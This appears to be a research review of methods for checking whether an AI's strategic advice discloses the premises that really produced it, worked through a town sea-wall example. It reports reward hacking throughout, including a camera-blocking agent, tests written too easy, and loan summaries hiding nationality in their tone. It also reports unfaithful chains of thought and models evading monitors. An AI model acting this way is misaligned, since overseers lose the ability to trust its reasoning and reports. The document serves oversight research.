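Developers could penalise concealment instead of rewarding disclosure. The evaluator will miss most hidden premises, but a large enough penalty can make up for that. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders takes the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be more severe when it is less certain.

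Suppose an AI gains G points by hiding a premise, and the evaluator catches it with probability p and deducts a penalty F. Hiding the premise is worth G − pF on average, so it doesn't pay if

F > G / p

A gain of 10 that the evaluator catches 2% of the time therefore needs a penalty above 500.

Saunders gives the example of an AI that writes an essay from a library far too large for its overseer to read. The overseer checks for plagiarism by comparing the essay with a few books chosen at random. She will rarely pick the right book, but a large enough penalty still deters copying. The random check of omitted premises described earlier could work the same way. It had about a one in ten chance of finding a single important omission, so in training, a penalty of 100 points would offset a gain of 10.

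Large penalties also affect honest work. If the checker wrongly accuses 1% of honest plans, a penalty of 500 lowers honest plans' scores by an average of 5 points. Saunders imagines an AI that must choose between writing about Shakespeare and an obscure blog post. Because so many people have written about Shakespeare, the AI might repeat one of them by accident. It therefore chooses the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more useful. An AI that drafts strategies might similarly avoid an ambitious plan because such a plan has more premises that could be wrong.

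A fixed penalty also makes hard-to-check plans more attractive. If the evaluator would catch a different hidden premise only 1% of the time, a penalty of 500 takes 5 points from the AI on average, less than the 10 it gains. Saunders would remove this incentive by setting the penalty for each hidden premise according to the chance of detecting it, but concedes that nobody is likely to know that chance exactly. He suggests using a cautious lower estimate, which makes the penalty larger than it needs to be.

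Rare penalties are also an unreliable way to teach. If an AI hides 100 premises and the evaluator has a 2% chance of catching each, there is about a 13% chance that she catches none. If she catches none, training on that batch would reward hiding premises. The method needs a way to prove that the AI hid or misstated something. A checker can find the survey of the limestone, but nobody can prove today that an AI understated the chance that residents will reject water meters in 2050.

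### Advice optimised for results if followed

Drexler's proposal to optimise advice for its results if the client follows it removes one reason to mislead her. Comparing two objectives shows why. Let m be a message that recommends a plan, P(m) the chance that the client accepts it, U(plan) the value of the results if she carries out the plan, and U₀ the value of the results if she does nothing. A system that optimises simply for results chooses the message with the highest value of

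P(m) × U(plan) + (1 − P(m)) × U₀

A system that takes acceptance for granted maximises only

U(plan)

For illustration, suppose that doing nothing about the sea is worth 40 points and the AI can send one of three messages.

| Message | Chance of acceptance | Value if carried out | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged wall, with a frank account of the risk to the strip of land | 0.50 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
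| Staged wall, with the risk played down | 0.95 | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| High wall, with a frank account | 0.90 | 70 | 67 | 70 |

The first objective favours the misleading message because that message does the most to get the better plan adopted. Under the second, both messages about the staged wall score 80, so the AI has no reason either to play down the risk or to be frank about it. Developers would therefore have to get a good explanation in some other way.

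Training on the second objective still needs measured results, which a forty-year plan lacks. Even if developers had records of past plans, those records could mislead them. For example, the towns that accepted staged walls may have already owned the land, and their results would then make the plan look safer than it is for a town that doesn't.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Developers can also train an AI to write solutions in which mistakes are easy to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to notice any error.

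OpenAI researchers first trained a model only to get the answer right. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. So training can make an AI's reasoning harder to judge even when the measure of success is accurate.

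The researchers then trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prover was sometimes told to be helpful and sometimes to be sneaky. Its reward depended on V, the verifier's score for the solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role:

- If V was positive, a helpful prover earned V for a correct solution and lost V for a wrong one.
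- If V was positive, a sneaky prover earned V for a wrong solution and lost V for a correct one.
- If V was zero or negative, either prover lost 1 point.

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest deceptive ones, so that old tricks would stop working. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early deceptive solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 9 × 5 as 36. A later one gave Shawna's age as 15 by multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three, but all its arithmetic after that was correct, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

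By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the untrained model's, even though a small model, rather than people, had checked solutions during training. But the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of roughly 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

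Kim and Lee use separate models for solving and explaining, which avoids most of the loss of accuracy from training one model to do both. They train a solver only to find the right answer, then train a translator to turn its solution into one that a weaker model can check. On school mathematics problems, their solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9%, and their version of the original method 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

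A translator may suit mathematics better than strategy. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which is a much weaker condition than the one used here. If a proof is valid, it doesn't matter whether the solver found the answer another way. But if a translator defends a staged wall with premises the planner never used, the official may check them all and still miss the premise that led to the recommendation.

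Both methods need known answers to train the verifier, and for a forty-year plan, developers can't tell which of the prover's solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that legibility learned on problems with known answers might carry over to other subjects, but they didn't test this. Developers could try planting false claims about existing conditions in plans, such as that the town already owns the strip of land, and training a verifier to find them. That might help it catch false claims of this kind, but not assumptions whose truth nobody knows yet.

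### Rewarding each step

Kirchner and colleagues' training scored whole solutions. Process-based supervision instead scores each step, which should make it harder for an AI to be rewarded for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tested this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), also on school mathematics problems with known answers. Training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on steps. But getting the steps right required either people's labels for individual steps or a reward model trained to imitate such labels. At best, 3.4% of correct answers had faulty reasoning, down from a previous best of 14.0%.

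A process reward model estimates the probability that each step in a solution is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 steps labelled by people. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so ten steps that were each 95% likely to be correct would give a score of about 0.60. They then had a language model write many solutions to each of 500 competition problems and used the reward model to pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The researchers did not use the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

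The advantage of labelling steps may be smaller than these results suggest. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie consider a task with H steps, in which each step has its own reward and the final outcome reveals only the total. They prove that if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from totals needs more data than learning from steps by at most a polynomial factor in H, rather than the exponential factor one might expect. For 20 steps, a polynomial factor such as H² is 400, while an exponential factor such as 2ᴴ is over a million.

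The theorem assumes that developers can observe the total reward. They can't do this for a forty-year plan, so step labels may be all they have. The theorem also assumes that the outcome measures the sum of the step rewards. This assumption fails when an AI reaches a correct answer through faulty reasoning and the developers care about the reasoning.

Labelling steps is harder outside mathematics. A labeller can check whether 9 × 5 is 36, but not whether there is a 10% chance that something blocks the second stage of the sea wall. She can check that the AI looked at the land register and used the same date in every calculation. For steps she cannot check, her label is again her opinion, and the AI can learn to write steps that she likes.

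### Approving actions in foresight

Scoring every step still leaves an AI free to use one step to prepare a trick in a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking and propose a way to prevent it. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action at step i according to its immediate reward plus the rewards expected later:

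rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA removes the later rewards and substitutes the overseer's approval, Aᵢ:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made before anyone sees the consequences. The AI can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer expects to help. An action that sets up a later trick earns no extra reward unless the overseer also approves of it.

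The researchers' loan experiment is the most relevant to disclosure because ordinary training distorted the AI's stated reasons. A language model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

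Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary said that she had very little debt relative to her income. When it described her as English, the summary warned that she had very little money left over. Each summary gave reasons that a loan officer might accept, and neither mentioned nationality. The researchers found the connection by changing only the nationality in the application. Under MONA, this change made little difference to the decisions.

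In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so poor programs passed. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests. In a third experiment, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes.

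Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA. These figures come from data released with the original research, so they aren't independent confirmation. That version of MONA also used ideal approval, calculated from the behaviour the researchers wanted. When Heath replaced it with approval from a trained model, the best agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to do the task or to cheat.

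In all three experiments, the researchers knew the answers or the desired behaviour, so they could measure the cheating. MONA itself can work without a measured result because the overseer gives approval in advance. Basing that approval on results can undo the protection. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking how it turned out, and the summaries soon began to signal nationality again. Ruling out approval based on results makes little difference for a forty-year strategy, since there are no results to use.

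But a written strategy can mislead in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent single-step tricks. If an AI writes a ten-page case for the staged wall and the official approves or rejects it as a whole, one persuasive but misleading page can still win approval for the whole case. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that letting an AI explain its action before the overseer approves it can make such tricks more likely. They recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the sea wall, the official would judge the chance of blocking, the cost and the interest rate separately before judging the whole plan.

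MONA can also reduce performance. An AI trained with it would have had difficulty learning AlphaGo's 37th move, because no expert would have approved the move in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought the harm those systems could do was limited enough for developers to detect bad behaviour and correct it.

### What can go wrong when people approve each step

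In an earlier critique of the same idea, *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that process-based supervision would solve the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding an AI for harmful actions that nobody noticed. But he expects it to teach the AI to propose steps that look better than they are. The AI's explanations might gradually become more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false wherever the overseer couldn't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than an AI that learns to seize power, but it is the main danger for an evaluator who relies on the explanations.

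Byrnes also doubts that an overseer who sees one step at a time can recognise a good one. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The overseer would need to know a great deal about the design to tell whether the question is useful, because the AI could have proposed a thousand others that sound just as reasonable and contribute nothing. If she has to redo most of the project to judge each step, the AI saves her little work. A good list of premises would make judging easier by showing her which part of the design depends on the steel, but she would still have to trust that the list was right.

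His objection about uncertainty applies to disclosure. An AI that says it is unsure about a laser safety rule might propose buying the official standard for $225. The overseer can't tell whether the AI is unsure or already knows the rule and has learned that careful-sounding proposals win approval. If the sea-wall AI had learned to state whatever confidence pleased its raters, the official could not use its stated uncertainty to decide how much to spend finding out who owns the strip of land. She could still ask someone else to estimate the chance that the wall would be blocked, and pay for a search of the land records if the two estimates differed.

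Byrnes expects the loss to be so large that such an AI might not accomplish anything important. He acknowledges that his view depends on how he expects advanced AI to learn, and that it may not apply to language models. An AI that only proposes strategies for people to decide on also needs less freedom than one that carries out a whole project, so the loss may be smaller for the uses this report considers.

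The version of the method he discusses also leaves the AI's thinking unsupervised between steps. The AI could spend five hours working out a proposal in a way no person can follow, and the overseer would judge only the sentence it produced at the end. She might approve buying the strip of land because the stated reason is sound, even if the AI chose the purchase for a different reason.

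## Are the stated premises the ones that produced the strategy?

Suppose the sea-wall AI recommends building the low wall first, saying that staging costs less on average and that the strip of land behind the wall is empty. The official finds both reasons convincing, but she still doesn't know whether the AI would have recommended something else if the strip had been full of houses.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. People often confuse the two. A separate program that writes the explanations, like Kim and Lee's translator, may make them plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful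 explanation of a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, and believes it shows how the program reached that prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, because anyone who understood that reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and make better decisions, even though the words had nothing to do with how the program reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since it simplifies the process it describes, so they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness.

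### When an unfaithful argument is good enough

A mathematician can accept a valid proof without knowing how its author thought of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the same idea to arguments from language models and calls it verifiability without transparency. In the paper's example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, she has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, regardless of how the AI produced the schedule or how it defends it.

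Part of the case for the staged wall can be checked without knowing how the AI chose it. The calculation that puts the wall's expected cost at £84.4 million is correct even if the AI did it after choosing the wall, and the official can look up who owns the strip. But Zhang and colleagues consider only statements that are definitely true or false, and they require checks with a known chance of exposing a false one. No check available today has a known chance of exposing a bad estimate of how likely something is to block the second stage in 25 years.

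The official depends on the AI's judgement for a premise like that. If the AI chose the staged wall because the mayor seemed to want it, and then picked a 10% chance of blocking to make the calculation support that choice, the official learns nothing about the land from the figure.

### Planting an influence

Researchers can't directly observe why a model gave an answer, but they can give it a reason to choose a particular answer and see whether it mentions that reason. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

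In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, while earlier tests had covered at most four. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's developer and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

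How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people, and the mayor's preference might influence a model in the same way. Young also describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that reports one kind of influence may therefore fail to report another.

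An official who reads only the final answer may miss even more. In a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Answers may also omit the hint because they are shorter, and a keyword search counts passing mentions as well as acknowledgements. The acknowledgement rates are uncertain too, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

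Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. When they ran the hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. The chains had therefore influenced those answers, even though they never mentioned the hint.

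If a model leaves out the hint only to be brief, it might mention it on another attempt. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 answers would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the formatting or in hidden labels, extra attempts made little difference.

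An official who never learns about the mayor's influence is misled whether the explanation is unfaithful or just incomplete. But if it is incomplete, she can ask the AI for its reasons several times and combine the answers. A premise that appears in one answer in eight has about an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 16 independent answers. She would still miss an influence that the AI never states.

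### Changing a premise

The official can also work in the other direction, by changing a premise the AI has stated and seeing whether its recommendation changes. For the sea wall, she or a technical colleague could do this in four steps:

1. Give the AI the original documents 20 times, each time in a new session, and count how often it recommends the staged wall. Answers vary from run to run, so one changed answer would mean little.
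2. Choose a premise from the AI's stated reasons and work out what it should recommend if that premise were different.
3. Change the premise in every document that mentions it, leave everything else alone, and run the AI another 20 times.
4. Compare the counts and read the new reasons.

Suppose the AI recommends the staged wall in 19 of the first 20 runs. The table lists four changes she might then try, one at a time.

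| Change to the documents | What the stated reasons imply | What it could mean if the AI mostly recommends the other wall |
|---|---|---|
| Houses now stand on the strip, so the town can never raise the wall | High wall, because staging now costs £160 million | The empty strip did not decide the recommendation, or the AI missed the change |
| The high wall costs £80 million instead of £100 million | High wall | The AI is not choosing by expected cost |
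| Flood damage would be £600 million instead of £300 million | Staged wall, which still costs only £96.4 million | The AI gives flood damage more weight than it stated |
| A letter reveals that the mayor prefers the high wall | Staged wall | The mayor's opinion influences the AI, although its reasons never mentioned it |

If all four results match the stated reasons, the official has good evidence that the AI's recommendation depends on these premises in roughly the way it described. The premises may still be false, since an AI can accurately report that it relied on an out-of-date land register.

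A mismatch needs more investigation. Suppose the AI still recommends the staged wall after the houses appear, but now argues that the town could raise the wall from the seaward side. If it never gave this reason in the first 20 runs, it may have settled on the wall first and found reasons afterwards. Or it may have had two reasons, each sufficient on its own, so removing one made no difference. She can test this by removing both.

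The houses also shouldn't change the recommendation if the AI is really using a 15% chance that the wall will need raising, instead of the 40% it stated. In that case, the official's test of the statement about the land would have revealed a false statement about the sea. Jacovi and Goldberg describe similar tests, in which researchers erase the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. They warn that these tests assume each part contributes independently, an assumption they don't necessarily endorse.

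Someone with access to the model's chain of thought could edit that instead of the documents, for example by replacing the 10% chance of blocking with 50%, and let the model continue. Staging would then cost £118 million, so the model should switch to the high wall if its choice depends on the written calculation. If it doesn't switch, its choice may not depend on the calculation, or it may have corrected the planted figure. The rest of its chain of thought might show which explanation is right.

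Testing the four changes takes 100 runs, including the original ones, which is practical for a sea wall. Testing 300 premises would take about 6,000, so it makes sense to start with the ones the argument for the strategy most depends on. The method also can't detect an influence that nobody thinks to vary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. An AI that passes the test with the houses should therefore still be given the one with the mayor.

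### What the chain of thought reveals

A chain of thought may reveal a problem even if it isn't a complete record of the model's reasoning. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a reader, usually another AI, can tell from the chain what the model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect chains of thought to be somewhat monitorable.

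One reason is that models need to write things down to solve hard problems. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer, which passes information through a fixed series of layers for each fragment of text. Results from a later layer can reach an earlier one only through the text the model writes, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through that text. The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, although this habit is less dependable.

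The sea-wall AI may need to write out some of its working to combine six estimates over 25 years. Favouring the mayor's choice takes hardly any reasoning, so the AI doesn't need to write that down. The chain of thought may therefore show how the AI calculated the costs but not why it favoured one wall.

Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose monitorability by changing how they train or design models. If developers reward the chain, as some of the step-by-step methods in the last section do, the model may learn to write steps that look good instead of steps it uses. Showing the chain to users could also reduce monitorability, because developers might come under pressure to train it to look safe. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing it.

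That is awkward for anyone who wants the official to see the AI's reasoning. Developers could leave the chain untrained and have the AI write her a separate explanation, but someone would then need to check that the explanation matches the chain.

OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model perform a task while a second, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. For example, the monitor might have to decide whether a hint changed the first model's answer. The score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, is

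share of real cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases in which the hint mattered and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. A coin toss scores about 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model was less monitorable than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. On most tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more.

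In two tests it did not. In one of them, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". If the mayor's preference influenced the sea-wall AI in the same way, the official could read the whole chain and find only sensible remarks about cost. However, Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so the official should read both the chain and the answer if she can.

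Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, so the chain remains worth reading. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

Future models may do less of their reasoning in words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more reasoning before the model writes anything. The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They did not claim that it necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

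### Asking the AI what it knows

The official could ask the AI whether the reservoir would leak or whether the mayor influenced its advice. But developers would first have to train it to answer such questions honestly, and they can reward only the answers they believe are honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this difficulty. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out but doesn't reveal in its output.

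In their example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, and chooses a sequence whose footage people like. Some sequences let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the AI has to represent the fake somewhere in its calculations, although the people watching can't see the difference.

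Developers could add a component called a reporter, which uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the same footage.

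Applied to reservoirs, the two might answer like this when an official asks whether a reservoir would leak:

| Site | When the question comes up | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid granite | Training | No | No |
| Limestone with sinkholes that anyone can see | Training | Yes | Yes |
| Limestone with hidden channels that only the AI has worked out | Use | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training and earn the same score, so developers can't use the score to tell which one they have. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it copies those mistakes. An AI that lists its own assumptions could also be acting as a human simulator.

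Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get more informative training data, but each could fail. Someone who secretly tampers with the vault could label those cases, because they know what they did even if other people are fooled. But a reporter could learn to simulate a more careful person who considers every trick a human could think of. AI assistants could teach the labellers more about the world, but the main AI may still learn things that nobody can explain to them with reasonable effort. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no concept of a diamond, so they might not know how to use it to answer the question.

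Changing what the training rewards may not work either. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the AI's internal state. A human simulator could still earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then describing it as if it were true.

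Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a case in which it would fail, so their examples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. They also consider only clear questions about the world, such as whether channels run through the limestone.

### Reading the model's internal representations

Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to recognise a particular property from the numbers inside a model as it works. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written a word, the probes did as well as an AI monitor that read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied afterwards did better than the monitor. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026),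 Wang, He and colleagues trained a program to recognise unfaithful chains from the way ideas develop inside the model.

Programs like these need labelled examples to learn from. Researchers can plant a hint and see whether it changed the answer, but nobody has a collection of strategies labelled with the premises that really produced them.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a technique that does not need such labels. Their Jacobian lens finds words that a model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them. The internal state at one layer is a list of numbers, h. The researchers measure how small changes in h affect the model's final layer at the same point in the text and later, and average the results over 1,000 passages to get a table of numbers, J. They then calculate

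word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into a score for each word, and softmax turns those scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words give a rough idea of what the model has in mind.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although neither word appeared in the copied text. In another test, Claude was asked to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude gave that answer. When the researchers swapped the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". This resembles the test with the houses on the strip, except that the researchers changed the premise inside the model.

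They also checked whether the patterns found by the lens matter more than the rest of the model's activity. They divided the model's internal pattern for each concept into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

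The lens can reveal thoughts that a model doesn't express. During safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" when the model apparently recognised that it was being tested. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

This still falls far short of recovering a strategy's premises. The basic lens finds single words or fragments, while a premise like "the town will be able to raise the wall in 25 years" combines several ideas with a date. If the lens showed "land" and "blocked" while the AI was planning the wall, the official could not tell whether the AI put the chance of blocking at 10% or 50%, or had considered the problem and dismissed it.

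A word's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model ignored the idea, either. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage written in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked when the events took place. Claude had used the tense without representing it in a form the lens could find. A planning AI might likewise rely on an assumption about property prices that the lens doesn't show.

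The technique also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a town official is unlikely to have unless the model is open-weight. If a developer or outside auditor ran the lens and found "mayor" among the top words while the AI compared the walls, they could tell her. That would not prove that the mayor's opinion had influenced the recommendation, but she could test this by removing every mention of him from the documents and running the AI another 20 times.

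## How can people check premises they could not have found themselves?

Even if the sea-wall AI recommends staging for the reasons it gives, those reasons may be false. The official could not have found most of them herself, because she doesn't know how to search the planning records of other coastal towns and would never have thought to look for a geological survey. But a premise can be much easier to check than to find, just as a crossword answer is easier to confirm than to think of.

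### Questioning one AI

In the simplest arrangement, one AI makes a claim and one person asks about it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule one random requirement at a time, and they work out when she has checked enough to accept it.

Suppose the strip of land behind the sea wall consists of 20 plots, and the AI claims that none of them has a building on it. The official would proceed like this:

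1. Before she talks to the AI, she fixes the claim and lists everything it requires, which here is one requirement per plot. If the AI later revises the claim, she starts again.
2. She draws a plot at random and asks the AI for the details, such as the entry in the land register.
3. She compares the details with the original records. If they don't match, or the plot has a building on it, she rejects the claim at once.
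4. If the check passes, she counts it as evidence and draws again. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold she set in advance, and rejects it if she runs out of time first.

She can also ask the AI to explain something, but an explanation doesn't count as evidence, however good it sounds.

The evidence is a number that starts at 1. Suppose one plot has a house on it, so the claim is false. A random check misses that plot with probability q = 19/20. If the official carries out each check correctly with probability c, the chance that the false claim passes a check is at most

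q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This assumes the worst case, in which every mistake she makes lets the claim through. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄. If she will tolerate a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, her threshold is 1/0.05, or 20. When she makes no mistakes, each passed check multiplies the evidence by about 1.05, so she needs 59 passed checks to reach 20.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees for a person checking a claim. If the claim is false, the probability that she accepts it is at most 5%, whatever the AI says. If it is true, the probability that she accepts it is at least (a × c)ⁿ, where a is the chance that the AI answers a question adequately and n is the number of checks. She needs both, because someone who rejects everything never accepts a false claim but also never approves a sound plan.

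The second guarantee weakens quickly as the number of checks grows. If she carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, she will get through 59 checks without a mistake only about 55% of the time, and misreading one plot number may make her reject a true claim. The table assumes that the AI always answers adequately.

| How she draws plots | Checks she carries out correctly | Number of checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
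|---|---|---|---|---|
| With repetition | All | 59 | 4.8% | 100% |
| With repetition | 99% | 60 | 4.8% | 55% |
| Without repetition | All | 19 | 5% | 100% |
| Without repetition | 99% | 20 | 1% | 82% |

Drawing with repetition wastes checks on plots she has already seen. With only 20 plots, she should check them all. Random draws are for lists too long to check in full, and even then the number of checks needed can be discouraging. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a ten-session conference has 100 requirements. An organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 random checks to meet the 5% target, and would almost certainly get at least one of them wrong.

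Using a more revealing check helps more than adding checks. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and gives C as the result. A person can test this without redoing the multiplication by picking a random list t of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so five such checks reduce the chance of missing an error to about 3% at most. Similarly, when the official compares the total of a budget with the treasurer's figure, she catches a mistake in any line unless mistakes cancel out.

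Nobody has yet tested the protocol on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model defended an answer and another questioned it, with no prescribed checks and no threshold for accepting the answer. The simulations therefore tested ordinary conversation. On one set of science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the correct first answers from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right. This suggests that an official who is satisfied with the AI's replies has learned little about whether its answer is right if the subject is too hard for her.

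### Which parts of a strategy can she check this way?

Zhang and colleagues' guarantees cover only statements that are definitely true or false and for which evidence is available. That excludes preferences and contested judgements, so the official can use the protocol to review only some of the claims a strategy depends on, not the whole strategy.

| Statement | Can she settle it with checks? |
|---|---|
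| None of the 20 plots has a building on it today | Yes, against the land register |
| With the AI's six figures, staging costs £84.4 million on average | Yes, by redoing the calculation |
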